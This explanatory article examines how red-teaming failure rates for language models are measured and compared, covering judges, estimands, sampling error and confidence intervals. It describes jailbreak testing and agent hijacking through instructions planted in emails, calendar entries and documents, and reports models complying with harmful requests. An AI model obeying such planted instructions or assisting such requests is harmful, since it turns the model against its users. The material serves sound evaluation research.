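# How far red-teaming failure rates can be trusted to compare the safety of language models

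## How red-teaming tests produce a failure rate

Red teaming means trying to make a system misbehave to find its weak points. The name comes from military exercises in which a "red team" plays the enemy. With a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, testers mostly ask for things the model ought to refuse, such as help with a chemical weapon or a phishing email, then reword or disguise the request if the plain version fails. Developers train their models to refuse such requests and often add filters. A red-teaming test checks how well the training and filters hold up against someone trying to get past them.

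Red-teaming at first produced a collection of examples. A tester would find a prompt that got the model to produce something offensive or dangerous and give it to the developer, who could then try to fix the problem. One example was enough to show a flaw, regardless of how often the prompt worked. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes how the practice has since moved from such qualitative findings towards numbers. Testers now routinely report the fraction of attacks that succeeded, and cite it as evidence that one system is more vulnerable than another or that a fix has worked. This fraction is the model's failure rate, which most of the literature calls the attack success rate (ASR).

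Measuring a failure rate takes many test questions, and in 2022 researchers began using language models to write them. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) used one model to write questions for a large chatbot and a classifier trained to spot offensive text to check every reply. Half a million questions drew 18,444 offensive replies, or 3.7%. The researchers then trained the question-writing model further, rewarding it for questions that drew offensive replies. In the most aggressive version, the rate rose above 40%, although the chatbot had not changed. The question-writing model was mostly repeating one kind of question that worked, and 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible", as in "what would you do if you were invisible?" In the same year, Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) released 38,961 attacks by human testers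 in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*.

### From request to rate

Red-teaming tests follow much the same steps whoever runs them. *When Scanners Lie* (Erez, Hofman and colleagues, 2026) describes these steps for automated tools. The tool sends prompts to the target model and records the responses, a judging component scores each response as 1 or 0, and the failure rate is the average score.

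A red-teaming test begins with a list of test requests. Each request is a harmful goal, such as getting instructions for a particular poison, and the model may see it in different words. Testers write the list themselves or borrow one, and lists of a few dozen or a few hundred requests are common.

The tester, a person or a program, then turns each request into one or more attempts, possibly several hundred. Each attempt ends in one response or one finished conversation. The simplest attempt sends the request unchanged, but most testers reword it, give it an innocent-looking setting, or work towards it over several messages.

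The target model is the system being tested. The term covers the model itself, its system prompt (standing instructions that the developer or an app supplies before the user types anything), settings such as the maximum answer length, and any filters on inputs or outputs. A product name does not specify all of these, so the same model may be a different target when reached through a phone app than through a developer's interface.

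Targets also tend to respond with some randomness. A language model draws each next fragment of text from a set of probabilities, so it can refuse a message the first time and comply with it the second. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. Erez and colleagues set it to zero, which removes nearly all of the randomness, and still repeated every run three times. The same difficulty arises outside red teaming. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, the security company Gray Swan runs each variant five times in its test of how often AI agents cheat at ordinary tasks.

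A judge then decides whether each response counts as a failure. People can do this, but they are slow, and a large test produces far more text than anyone wants to read. Automated judges are either rule-based or model-based. Rule-based judges look for set patterns, such as the stock phrases of a refusal. They cost almost nothing to run and always give the same verdict on the same text. Model-based judges are language models that read the request and the response together, often applying written criteria. Erez and colleagues found that 82% of the built-in judges in Garak, a widely used open-source testing tool, were rule-based. Both kinds must score each response as 1 or 0, even when the target apologizes and then supplies the instructions anyway, or agrees to help but produces nonsense.

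The last step is to divide the number of failures by a total. Some testers divide by the number of attempts and others by the number of test requests, and the results can differ when a request gets more than one attempt. Suppose a tester makes ten attempts at each of 50 requests and succeeds 20 times, all on the same four requests. The target has then failed on 4% of attempts and 8% of requests, and either figure is a correct failure rate. In its public competitions, Gray Swan counts each message a user sends as an attempt, so a long conversation with one success at the end adds many attempts to the denominator. Other organizations instead report the share of requests that the model refused or answered harmlessly.

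### Kinds of tester

The simplest red-teaming test uses a fixed test set, which gives every model the same prompts, word for word, however it responds. Sehwag (2026), in *Introducing DualChem*, presents a recent one for chemistry, which the company Scale AI made with the AI center of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring*, a survey of many models, uses figures from two older sets, StrongREJECT and SOSBench. On the chemistry part of SOSBench, only 30% of the models refused more than 80% of the harmful queries. Fixed sets are cheap and easy to repeat, and they treat every model alike. But they can become less reliable over time, because developers can train on public prompts, deliberately or by accident. Gray Swan keeps its test items private for this reason.

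Automated scanners such as Garak are mostly very large fixed sets of known attacks, sorted by category, with software that sends the prompts and records and judges the responses. Erez and colleagues ran 25 of Garak's categories against three models, with up to 100 prompts per category in each run, which produced about 23,000 responses to judge. With that many responses, an automated judge is almost the only practical choice.

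An adaptive automated tester changes its approach in response to what the target does. It is usually another language model, and the question-writer that Perez and colleagues trained was an early example. A campaign is a whole adaptive attack, in which each attempt builds on the ones before it. NIST concluded from its own experiments that evaluations need to be adaptive, because a new system may well withstand known attacks and still fall to others. However, adaptive testing means that two models no longer face the same test, because each faces the attacks the tester came up with against it.

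Human testers adapt too, and they vary the most. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Application*, a textbook chapter on measuring AI systems, separates unstructured testing, where people get a broad instruction and use their imagination, from structured testing, where they get assigned categories, difficulty targets and a scoring guide. Unstructured testing is good for finding unexpected problems, but it is a poor basis for a standard measurement because nobody knows beforehand how hard the attempts will be or what they will cover. A fixed budget can also be spent in different ways. Fifty people spending an hour each on a wide range of attacks will cover more kinds of attack, while five experts spending ten hours each on a single kind will find harder cases.

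The size of human tests varies just as much. In a month-long public competition in spring 2025, run with the UK's AI Security Institute, Gray Swan (2025) recorded 1.8 million attempts against 22 models and 62,000 successes, about 3.4 per hundred attempts. The study reported in Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds* was far smaller. Its testers posed as people planning school shootings, assassinations and bombings. It still produced a ranking, in which Perplexity gave help in 100% of its responses and Meta AI in 97%.

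### Where the rates appear

Developers publish failure rates in system cards, the documents released with new models. In its July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports high rates of harmless responses to harmful requests sent as single messages, and compares the model with its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.8. It also reports how often the model refuses harmless requests, because a model that refused everything would have a failure rate of zero but be useless. Some published rates are very small. Digital Applied (2026), a firm that reviewed the 319-page card for Claude Fable 5, highlights a test in which an adaptive tester made 200 attempts per scenario to derail the model during coding work. The tester's success rate was 0.41%, compared with 2.09% for Opus 4.8.

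Governments also run their own tests. In September 2025, the NIST center that worked on DualChem, best known as CAISI (now CAISSI), evaluated models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. When tested with a common jailbreaking technique (a known way around a model's refusals), DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the US reference models, according to NIST. A newer evaluation, of the Chinese model GLM-5.2, tested agent hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that an AI agent will read while working for someone else. CAISI started from 31 publicly known attacks and used a separate set of trial cases to find which worked best against each model, for each of four malicious tasks and three routes in (email, calendar entries and documents). It then measured the failure rate on fresh cases. The published figure therefore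 reflects each model's resistance to the most effective attack on the list, and the average failure rate over all 31 would presumably have been lower.

Public trackers cover models from many developers. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* lists 54 models by the chance that a single attempt to get help with chemical weapons succeeds. In early December 2026, the figure was 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 2.3% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. The same site also publishes results from human red-teaming competitions. In the November 2026 competition, the success rate per attempt ranged from 0.3% for the hardest of 24 models to break to 11.4% for the easiest. Instead of using a rate, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organization FAR.AI, ranks four models by what it would cost an attacker to break each one reliably. Two could each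 be broken for under $300, and the other two were not reliably broken.

### Two models and fifty requests

Most people will read a list of failure rates as a safety ranking. Stanford AIMS Lab describes the usual reasoning, which is that model A is safer than model B because A has a failure rate of 0.12 and B has a rate of 0.31.

In a made-up example, testers send the same 50 requests once to each of two models, A and B. The judge marks 3 of A's responses and 8 of B's as failures, so A's failure rate is 6% and B's is 16%.

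If the judge scored them correctly, A did better on those 50 attempts. But people choosing a model want to know its true rate, which is the share of attempts on which it would fail if the tester could keep drawing new requests of the same kind and making new attempts at them forever. No one can observe that rate, and the 6% is an estimate of it, much as a poll of a thousand voters is an estimate of how the country will vote.

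Estimates from 50 attempts vary considerably from test to test. Suppose that A's true rate is 6% and that each result is independent of the others. A test of this size would produce exactly 3 failures less than a quarter of the time. About one test in 22 would produce no failures, and about one in 13 would produce six or more.

A confidence interval is a range around the estimate that indicates how much the estimate could vary by chance. If many testers repeated the same test with fresh draws and each computed a 95% interval, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true rate. The percentage describes how the method performs over many tests, though people often misread it as the probability that one particular computed interval contains the true rate. For the two models the intervals are wide, roughly 2% to 16% for A and 8% to 29% for B by one common method. They overlap, but determining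 whether the gap could be due to chance requires a test of the difference itself.

Error bars do not represent the same thing in every published chart. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which assesses a model's skill at hacking and not its resistance to misuse, uses 95% confidence intervals. The bars in CAISI's hijacking results for GLM-5.2 show one standard error, so they are only about half as long as 95% intervals would be. Someone comparing the two by eye would think the GLM-5.2 results much more precise than they are.

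An ordinary interval accounts only for random variation in sampling. Stanford AIMS Lab recommends intervals that also allow for the judge's mistakes, which takes extra work because someone has to measure how often the judge is wrong. If the judge in the example misses half of the real failures, or the 50 requests are all easy to refuse, the ordinary interval will be around the wrong failure rate and no wider to account for the error.

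## What quantity a failure rate estimates

The failure rates of models A and B, 6% and 16%, estimate their true rates on requests of the same kind as the 50 in the test. Those true rates depend on which requests count as the same kind. A model's true rate on requests about chemical weapons would differ from its rate on requests for phishing emails, and both would change if the tester made ten attempts per request or used a stricter definition of failure. Statisticians call the quantity being estimated the estimand. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that red-teaming studies often publish a failure rate without specifying its estimand.

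### Three kinds of claim

Chouldechova and colleagues use an imaginary medical trial to explain the problem. Doctors give some patients a new treatment and others the standard one. Three years later, 65% of patients on the new treatment are alive, compared with 40% of those on the standard one.

Saying that more patients in a trial survived for three years on a new treatment is a descriptive claim, because it covers only those patients. Saying that the treatment keeps more people alive for three years is an inferential claim, because it extends the result to other patients like them. It needs a trial large enough that luck is an unlikely explanation. Saying that the treatment is better is an evaluative claim. It also needs three-year survival to be a good measure of "better", and someone worried about side effects or cost might reasonably disagree that it is.

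Claims about failure rates can be descriptive, inferential or evaluative. "A failed 3 times and B failed 8 times" is descriptive because it reports the result of one test. "A would fail less often than B on requests like these" is inferential, and "A is safer than B" is evaluative. Most people who look up a safety ranking want the evaluative claim, but the test establishes only the descriptive one.

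Getting from a measured failure rate to a conclusion about a model's safety can take several steps. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) treats each step as a separate inference with its own conditions, so one failed step can undermine the conclusion. For a red-teaming test, the steps might run from results on 50 phishing requests to phishing requests in general, then to other harmful requests, then to "safety", and finally to a decision about which model to buy.

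A comparison can also fail when the data are accurate and plentiful. Suppose the doctors had compared two-year survival on the new treatment with three-year survival on the standard one. Everyone alive after three years was also alive after two, so the new treatment could look better even if the two were equally effective. Chouldechova and colleagues found a similar mismatch in a published comparison of two attack methods, which scored one method on the best of 392 responses to each request and the other on a single response.

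### The threat model

In computer security, a threat model describes what an attacker wants and what the attacker can do. Chouldechova and colleagues add probabilities to this, so that the threat model defines a number. Their version has three parts:

- *s*, the success criterion, which gives 1 to a response that really is a failure for that request and 0 to any other response
- *D*, the distribution of requests, meaning which harmful requests count and how often each one comes up
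- *C*, the attack conditions, such as what the tester knows about the target and what resources the tester has.

For a test with one attempt per request, the estimand is then

α = Pr[*s*(*R*, *P*) = 1],

where *P* is a random request from *D* and *R* is the target's response to it under conditions *C*. Testers cannot observe *s* or *D* directly. The success criterion is what a perfectly reliable expert would decide, and the judge is a stand-in for that expert. The list of test requests is a stand-in for *D*.

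Changing any of the three parts changes α. One judge might count every response that is not a refusal as a success, while another counts only responses with usable instructions. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) notes that researchers designed the popular automated judges around different ideas of a successful attack. Two studies with different judges may therefore be estimating different quantities, even if each judge applies its own standard without error.

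The distribution of requests makes it hard to compare a model's failure rates on, say, crime and adult content, because nobody has a good way to make the two sets of requests equally difficult. Chouldechova and colleagues compare this to giving a novice-level test in one subject and a graduate-level test in the other. They think the comparison would make sense if both sets matched what real users ask, but it would then measure the model's behavior in ordinary use. Even if the failure rates differed, the model might be equally vulnerable to both kinds of attack.

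Even with a fixed list of requests, a failure rate can estimate two different quantities. NIST's *New Report: Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026) distinguishes a model's accuracy on the exact questions in a benchmark (a standard test set) from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. The second needs a wider confidence interval, because the benchmark could have included other questions. NIST found pairs of models that differed significantly on the benchmark's own questions but not on the wider population. A red-teaming failure rate can likewise estimate how often a model fails on the listed requests or on the wider population of similar requests. The wider population is usually the one that matters, because attackers do not choose their requests from the tester's list.

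Attack conditions include the number of attempts, and testers also have to decide how to combine the results. The share of attempts that succeed is a different quantity from the share of requests on which at least one attempt succeeds. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) found that the ranking of two attack methods reversed when only the number and arrangement of attempts changed. Other choices are easier to miss, such as whether to use one attack template for every request or build a new attack for each, and whether to develop the attacks on the target itself or on another model. Papers use the term "attack success rate" for the results of all these tests.

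A single test can also produce more than one ranking. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) gave eight models that anyone can download the same 264 requests, first unchanged and then disguised by known attack techniques. Unsafe responses rose from 11.08% to 18.65% on average. The benchmark's main measure is this rise, called the resilience gap. A model that went from 2% unsafe to 10% would have a gap of 8 percentage points, while one that went from 20% to 22% would have a gap of 2. The second model would rank as more resilient even though it failed more than twice as often under attack. Both measures are legitimate, but someone choosing a model for a public website would probably care more about the failure rate under attack.

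Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, concludes that a harm rate depends on the model, the method of attack, the scoring rule, the threat model and the sampling together, and so is not a property of the model. A tester can change the rate without changing the model. The phrase "the model's failure rate" is harmless as long as the other four factors stay fixed.

### Two conditions for a meaningful comparison

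Chouldechova and colleagues give two conditions that together are enough to make a comparison of failure rates meaningful. Conceptual coherence means that the difference between the two estimands, if known exactly, would be good evidence for the claim about safety. Measurement validity means that the measured rates accurately reflect those estimands.

This position is softer than the group's earlier one. *AI Red Teaming Through the Lens of Measurement Theory*, a workshop paper by Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2024), concluded that attack success rates generally should not be compared across time, settings or systems. The later paper says that the evidence often doesn't support such comparisons, and sets out what would make them acceptable. The later position seems right to me only in that it can be checked case by case, unlike a general warning.

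More data helps meet neither condition. A million patients would not make two-year survival comparable with three-year survival. Larger samples do not correct invalid measurements either, and can make them more misleading. Suppose that B's true failure rate is 16%, but the judge misses half of the real failures and never records a false one. The measured rate will tend towards 8%. With 4 recorded failures in 50 attempts, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 3% to 19%, which includes the true rate. With 400 in 5,000, it runs from about 7% to 9%, far below the true rate.

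A measurement can also be perfectly accurate and have nothing to do with safety. Chouldechova and colleagues imagine a test that counts a response as a failure if it contains the word "hibiscus". A simple text search would judge every response correctly, and a tester with enough money could measure each model's hibiscus rate to three decimal places. The estimand would also be the same for any two models being compared. The comparison would still lack conceptual coherence, because a difference in hibiscus rates is no evidence about safety.

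Real tests have milder versions of this problem. *RefusalBench* (2026) tested models on biological research prompts and found that ranking them by refusal rate gave the wrong order for safety. Kimi K2.6 had the highest refusal rate but barely distinguished between more and less dangerous prompts. Grok 4.20 refused about half as often as Claude Opus 4.7 and was better at telling more dangerous prompts from less dangerous ones. A buyer who worries only about misuse might not mind a model that refuses too much, but a biology lab would. More testing will not settle their disagreement, because they define safety differently.

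In *Position: Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) distinguish conceptual debates about how to define what is being measured from operational debates about whether a test measures the agreed concept well. They want testers to write the definition down before building the test, partly so that people who are not engineers can argue with it. In their example of measuring text that demeans social groups, disabled people might object that the definition leaves out calling them "inspirational". They would find it much harder to raise that objection if they had only the software to examine.

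Wallach and colleagues also respond to the objection that current tests are flawed but "kind of work". They argue that this is no longer good enough now that so many people use these systems. That is fair for high-stakes decisions, but a rough test may well be enough for a developer who wants a quick check during training.

### Uses that need no comparison

Much red teaming does not involve comparing rates. If a tester gets a model to give working instructions for a poison, that one response proves the model can do it. The tester doesn't need a distribution of requests or a representative sample, only a reliable check that the instructions work. Chouldechova and colleagues exempt such existence proofs from their criticism, along with searches for problems that nobody had thought to look for.

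Kaur measures the strength of such a finding in odds. If the confirmation procedure gives a false positive one time in 100, a confirmed failure multiplies the odds that the model is capable of the behavior by about 100. For very rare behavior, a test with no failures barely changes those odds, however many attempts it includes.

The same study can contain both an existence proof and a comparison. The testers who posed as would-be attackers proved that both Perplexity and Meta AI would assist someone planning violence. The claim that Meta AI is the safer of the two is a comparison, so it needs both of the conditions above. Likewise, a developer who says after a fix that an attack no longer works may just be describing a repeated test, but one who says the model is now safer is comparing two versions of it.

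### The argument from a shared test

Defenders of rankings have a good reply to much of this. They can admit that the judge is imperfect and the requests are an odd selection, and point out that both models faced the same judge and the same requests. Any faults in the test then affect both models alike. The levels may be wrong, but the order should still be right. Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

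1. Both measured rates estimate the same quantity, with the same success criterion, distribution of requests and attack conditions.
2. The judge misses real failures equally often for both models, and wrongly flags harmless responses equally often for both.
3. The test requests favor neither model.
4. The tester is equally suited to attacking both.

If these hold, the model with the higher measured rate also has the higher true rate, apart from chance.

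Other kinds of AI testing provide some support for trusting the order of models' failure rates more than the rates themselves. Freiesleben and Zezulka describe how researchers rebuilt ImageNet, a famous test of image recognition, with new photographs. The models did about 11% to 14% worse, but their ranking stayed the same. Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that claims about rankings are more modest than claims about absolute error rates, and better supported. An essay from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, *the emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, goes further and calls rankings, rather than scores, the main scientific product of benchmarks.

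The same pattern appears among the judges in *K-Bench* (2026), which tests models on scientific tasks. Three AI judges put 1,602 runs in nearly the same order but disagreed about how good the runs were. Two judges' scores put two of nine models at 8 or higher, while the third judge's scores put none that high. The agreement on order is encouraging, although it could come from a bias the judges share.

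I would not carry the ImageNet result straight over to red teaming.

ImageNet's photographs are not adapted to the model being tested, and the models trained on broadly the same data. Language models train on different and mostly undisclosed data, so, according to the Max Planck essay, a worse model may score higher only because its training prepared it better for the test. *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2026) reports that language model benchmarks give conflicting rankings even when they aim to test similar skills. Its remedy is to give every model the same extra training before the test. That would be awkward in red teaming, because the extra training could change the refusals that the tester wants to measure.

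One of the four premises, that the failure rates have the same estimand, is a matter of definition, so testers can mostly arrange it in advance. It does not require identical procedures. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of measuring toxic speech in Canada, where English and French need different tests but can share one definition of toxicity. Identical procedures are also not enough, because a developer may have trained the newer of two models on the test questions.

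If a judge has the same error rates on two models, their measured failure rates will on average be in the correct order, provided the judge flags real failures more often than harmless responses. The ratio between the measured rates can still be wrong. Suppose a judge catches 80% of real failures and wrongly flags 5% of harmless responses, and two models have true failure rates of 10% and 20%. The first model's measured rate will average 12.5% (80% of 10, plus 5% of 90) and the second's will average 20%. The second model then appears to fail 1.6 times as often as the first, when it actually fails twice as often. Equal judge error therefore doesn't justify statements like "twice as safe". If the judge's error rates differ between the models, the order can also be wrong.

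The premise about requests is hard to satisfy because a list can favor one model without containing any mistakes. For example, model A might fail on 2% of chemistry requests and 20% of fraud requests, while model B fails on 10% and 8%. On a list that is four-fifths chemistry and one-fifth fraud, A's failure rate is 5.6% and B's is 9.6%. On a list that is four-fifths fraud and one-fifth chemistry, A's rate is 16.4% and B's is 8.4%. The ranking reverses even though both models face the same requests on each list. Evaluators can determine the appropriate mix only from the threat model. The mix matters much less when one model does better on every kind of request.

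Familiar attacks can also favor a model. In the MLCommons test, three of the five larger models gave fewer unsafe responses to the disguised requests than to the plain ones. Maple and colleagues suggest several possible reasons, including real robustness and errors by the judge. Another is that some models refuse anything that looks like a known attack, whatever it asks for. Such a model would do well against known attacks but might do much worse against new ones.

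A tester can be equally suited to two models while using different attacks on them. In its hijacking test, for example, CAISI chose the most effective attack for each model. This is arguably fairer than using the same attack on every model, because an attack developed on model A may work better on A than on B for reasons that have little to do with their general safety. A tester equally suited to both models can still be useless for comparing them. Kaur notes that a procedure that succeeds 90% of the time against both safe and unsafe models provides no evidence about which kind a given model is.

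Psychologists call the general requirement measurement invariance, which means that the items on a test measure the same thing in every group that takes it. *Position: Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) calls it a necessary condition for valid comparisons between populations, and criticizes people for giving human personality tests to language models without checking for it. Two language models are more alike than a model and a person, which is a reason to expect invariance, but testers still have to check for it.

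They cannot check it from the two failure rates alone. They also need evidence such as human verdicts on a sample of each model's responses, or results from a second list of requests or a second tester. Chouldechova and colleagues warn that problems are often impossible to correct afterwards unless testers kept very detailed records.

A comparison can be sound even if its premises hold only approximately, especially when the gap in failure rates is large. NIST found a gap of 94% against 8% between DeepSeek's most secure model and the US reference models, which is too large for any ordinary difference in judge error to explain. The choice of attack is a more plausible concern, because those figures came from one common jailbreaking technique. If the US developers had trained their models against it and DeepSeek had not, the gap would be real for that technique but could be much smaller for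 others.

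## Sampling error in one model's failure rate

Even if the judge made no mistakes and everyone agreed on the estimand, Model A's 3 failures in 50 would still depend partly on chance. Another 50 requests of the same kind might have produced more failures, and the same 50 might have produced a different number if run again, because the model samples its responses at random. Repeating the same requests reduces only the chance variation in the responses, which matters when deciding how to spend a testing budget.

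### Luck in the requests and in the responses

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random draw from a vast, imaginary population of questions. The paper is about tests of ability, but the algebra carries over to red teaming. Give each request *i* a failure probability *xᵢ*, which is the share of attempts on which the model would fail if the tester repeated that request forever. The score on a single attempt is then

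*sᵢ* = *xᵢ* + *εᵢ*,

where *sᵢ* is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, and *εᵢ* is the luck of that particular response, which averages out to zero. If the tester draws *n* requests independently and tries each one once, the measured failure rate *p̂* has the variance

Var(*p̂*) = (Var(*x*) + E[*σᵢ*²]) / *n*.

Var(*x*) is large when some requests are much more likely to succeed than others. E[*σᵢ*²] is the average variance of the score on a given request, and is large when the model often refuses a request on one attempt and complies with it on another. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) calls the first part data noise and the second prediction noise. The square root of the whole expression is the standard error, roughly the typical distance between the measured rate and the true one.

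When every score is 1 or 0 and each request gets one attempt, the two parts always add up to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the true failure rate. We can therefore estimate the total from a single run, but not the size of each part. Suppose three models all have a true failure rate of 6%. The first has a 6% chance of failing on each request. The second always fails on 6 requests in every 100 and never on the rest. The third fails half the time on 12 requests in every 100 and never on the rest. With 50 requests and one attempt each, all three have a standard error of 3.4 percentage points.

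The models' standard errors differ once the tester repeats requests. If the tester averages *K* attempts at each request, E[*σᵢ*²] shrinks to E[*σᵢ*²]/*K*, while Var(*x*) stays the same. The table gives the standard errors in percentage points. The last two columns both use 500 attempts.

| How the model fails | 50 requests, once each | 50 requests, ten times each | 500 requests, once each |
|---|---|---|---|
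| 6% of the time on every request | 3.4 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Always on 6% of requests | 3.4 | 3.4 | 1.1 |
| Half the time on 12% of requests | 3.4 | 2.4 | 1.1 |

New requests reduce the variance at least as much as repeats do, and usually more. However, repeats are easy to run and good requests are hard to write, so a tester may reasonably do some of both. In Miller's example, the probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Two attempts per question cut the variance by a third, four by half and six by five-ninths, and no number of attempts can cut it by more than two-thirds.

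Real models are probably closest to the third row. Chouldechova and colleagues estimated the success probability of a single attempt for each of 100 harmful requests, and found that it varied between requests. Wang measured both kinds of noise in the difference between two models' scores on tests of ability, and usually found more noise from the responses than from the questions. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, the standard error due to the questions was typically less than half of that due to the responses. Much of the difficulty that two models share cancels out when their scores are subtracted. This doesn't happen with one model's failure rate, so the choice of requests will matter more there.

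Running the same test several times and using the spread of the results as the error bar is a common mistake. Wang points out that this spread misses the data noise completely. A model that always gave the same response to the same request would have the same failure rate on every run, so the spread would be zero, but the rate could still be far off because of which requests were on the list.

Testers can also remove most of the luck in the responses by setting the temperature to zero, but Miller advises against this unless they want to know how the model behaves at that setting. In an example with true-or-false questions, the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly between 0 and 1. At temperature zero the model always gives its likelier answer, so every chance becomes 0 or 1 and Var(*x*) triples, from 1/12 to 1/4. The total variance with one attempt per question was already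 1/4, so the tester gains nothing and can no longer reduce the variance with repeats. The average score can change too. In red teaming, a request that gets a harmful response one time in five might never get one at temperature zero, though ordinary users would still get it.

### Requests that nobody drew at random

All of this assumes that testers drew the requests at random from a population, which they rarely do. They write requests by hand, borrow them from older lists, or choose them for being difficult. In *Proprietary Problems*, a Cisco study of 15 commercial models, Conley and Chang (2026) used a list that balanced breadth of coverage against prompts with a high success rate. They warn that the results do not estimate how common such failures are in the real world. When Anthropic released Claude 2 in July 2023, it said that its internal test used "a large representative set of harmful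 prompts" (quoted in SiliconANGLE, 2023), but nobody keeps a register of harmful requests for such a set to represent.

An interval around such a rate still means something, but it needs a more careful reading.

Someone who cares only about the requests on the list can ignore the data noise. Wang compares this to a driving test with published questions, where the point is to know those particular answers. For the third model in the table, the standard error for one run of a typical list of 50 requests would then be about 2.4 percentage points instead of 3.4, so the usual interval would be too wide. A developer checking whether a fix works on known failures might want the smaller standard error.

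The other reading is that the interval describes how much the failure rate would vary among new lists written by the same people in the same way. It does not cover anything those lists would share, such as writers who know a lot about phishing and little about chemistry. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), the full version of the NIST work on benchmark questions and wider populations, uses a statistical model to estimate each item's difficulty and divide the variance among its sources. This helps in understanding a list, but no statistical model can estimate the difficulty of a kind of request that nobody included.

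### Four ways to compute an interval

The interval in most textbooks relies on the central limit theorem, which says that averages of many independent results approximately follow a bell curve, the normal distribution. For a failure rate, the 95% version is

*p̂* ± 1.96 × √(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n*).

For model A's 3 failures in 50, this formula gives an interval of −0.6% to 12.6%, although a failure rate cannot be negative. If there are no failures, *p̂* is 0 and so is the part under the square root, so the interval runs from 0% to 0%. A single refused request would then be enough to conclude that the model never fails. This happens because the formula uses the measured rate to estimate how much that rate varies, so a test that finds too few failures by chance also makes the result look more precise than it is.

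The Wilson interval avoids this by starting from the true rate. It includes every possible true rate *p* for which the measured rate would be within 1.96 standard errors, using the standard error that *p* itself implies. As *Cortex* (2026), a technical report on coding agents, sets out, its two ends solve

(*p̂* − *p*)² = *z*² *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*,

with *z* = 1.96 for a 95% interval. If there are no failures, the lower end is 0 and the upper end is *z*²/(*n* + *z*²). For 50 requests that is 3.84/53.84, or 7.1%.

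The Clopper-Pearson interval uses exact probabilities instead of the bell curve. For 3 failures in 50, its upper end is the true rate at which a test would produce 3 or fewer failures only 2.5% of the time. Its lower end is the true rate at which a test would produce 3 or more failures only 2.5% of the time. The interval contains the true rate in at least 95% of tests, whatever that rate is, but usually in more than 95%, so it tends to be wider than necessary.

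The Beta-posterior interval is Bayesian, meaning that it starts from a prior belief about the true rate and updates it with the results. If the prior treats every rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely, then after *k* failures in *n* requests the updated belief is a Beta(1 + *k*, 1 + *n* − *k*) distribution, and the interval is the middle 95% of it. The true rate has a 95% probability of being inside this interval, which people often wrongly assume of a confidence interval. The drawback is that this probability depends on the prior, which here treats a failure rate of 90% as just as likely as one of 1%.

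| Method | 0 of 50 | 3 of 50 (model A) | 8 of 50 (model B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0% to 0% | −0.6% to 12.6% | 5.8% to 26.2% |
| Wilson | 0% to 7.1% | 2.1% to 16.2% | 8.3% to 28.5% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 0% to 7.1% | 1.3% to 16.5% | 7.2% to 29.1% |
| Beta posterior | 0.05% to 7.0% | 2.2% to 16.2% | 8.4% to 28.6% |

The Wilson figures are the 2% to 16% and 8% to 29% given earlier for the two models. The choice among the last three methods hardly matters here. The normal interval's upper end is too low in all three columns, which makes the model look safer than the data support.

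Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested these methods on simulated data, where the true rate is known. They drew 100 true rates uniformly from between 0 and 1, and for each one generated 200 data sets each of 3, 10, 30 and 100 items. They repeated this five times and counted how often each kind of interval contained the true rate. With 100 items, 95% normal intervals contained it only 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals, which come from resampling the data thousands of times, also fell short. Wilson and Bayesian intervals contained it close to 95% of the time, even with very few items.

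The 2.5-point shortfall is an average over true rates from 0 to 1, and the normal interval does worst near the ends, where the failure rates of well-defended models usually are. For a true rate of 6% and 50 requests, the normal interval contains the true rate in only 81% of tests, because any test with zero or one failure gives an interval that ends below 6%. The Wilson interval contains it in 97%.

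Bowyer and colleagues accept that the normal interval works well with thousands of items, but decline to say how many are enough. Conley and Chang used it with 2,006 single-message requests per model. Claude Opus 4.5 failed on 2.19% of them, for which the normal interval is 1.6% to 2.8% and the Wilson interval is 1.6% to 2.9%, a difference too small to change a decision. But they also divide their multi-message attacks by model and topic, which leaves about five attacks in most cells. As Conley and Chang say, a 0% or 100% in such a cell can occur by chance. With 0 failures in 5 attacks, the Wilson interval goes up to 43%.

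People can dispute the choice of prior in the Bayesian method. Bowyer and colleagues kept the prior flat and reran their simulations with models that mostly did well or mostly did badly. The Bayesian intervals generally still did no worse than those based on the normal approximation. For a simple count of failures, the Wilson interval needs no prior, and standard software computes it in one line of code.

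### No failures in fifty requests

If the true failure rate is *p* and the results are independent, the probability of getting through *n* requests with no failures is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual upper bound is the value of *p* at which this probability falls to 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

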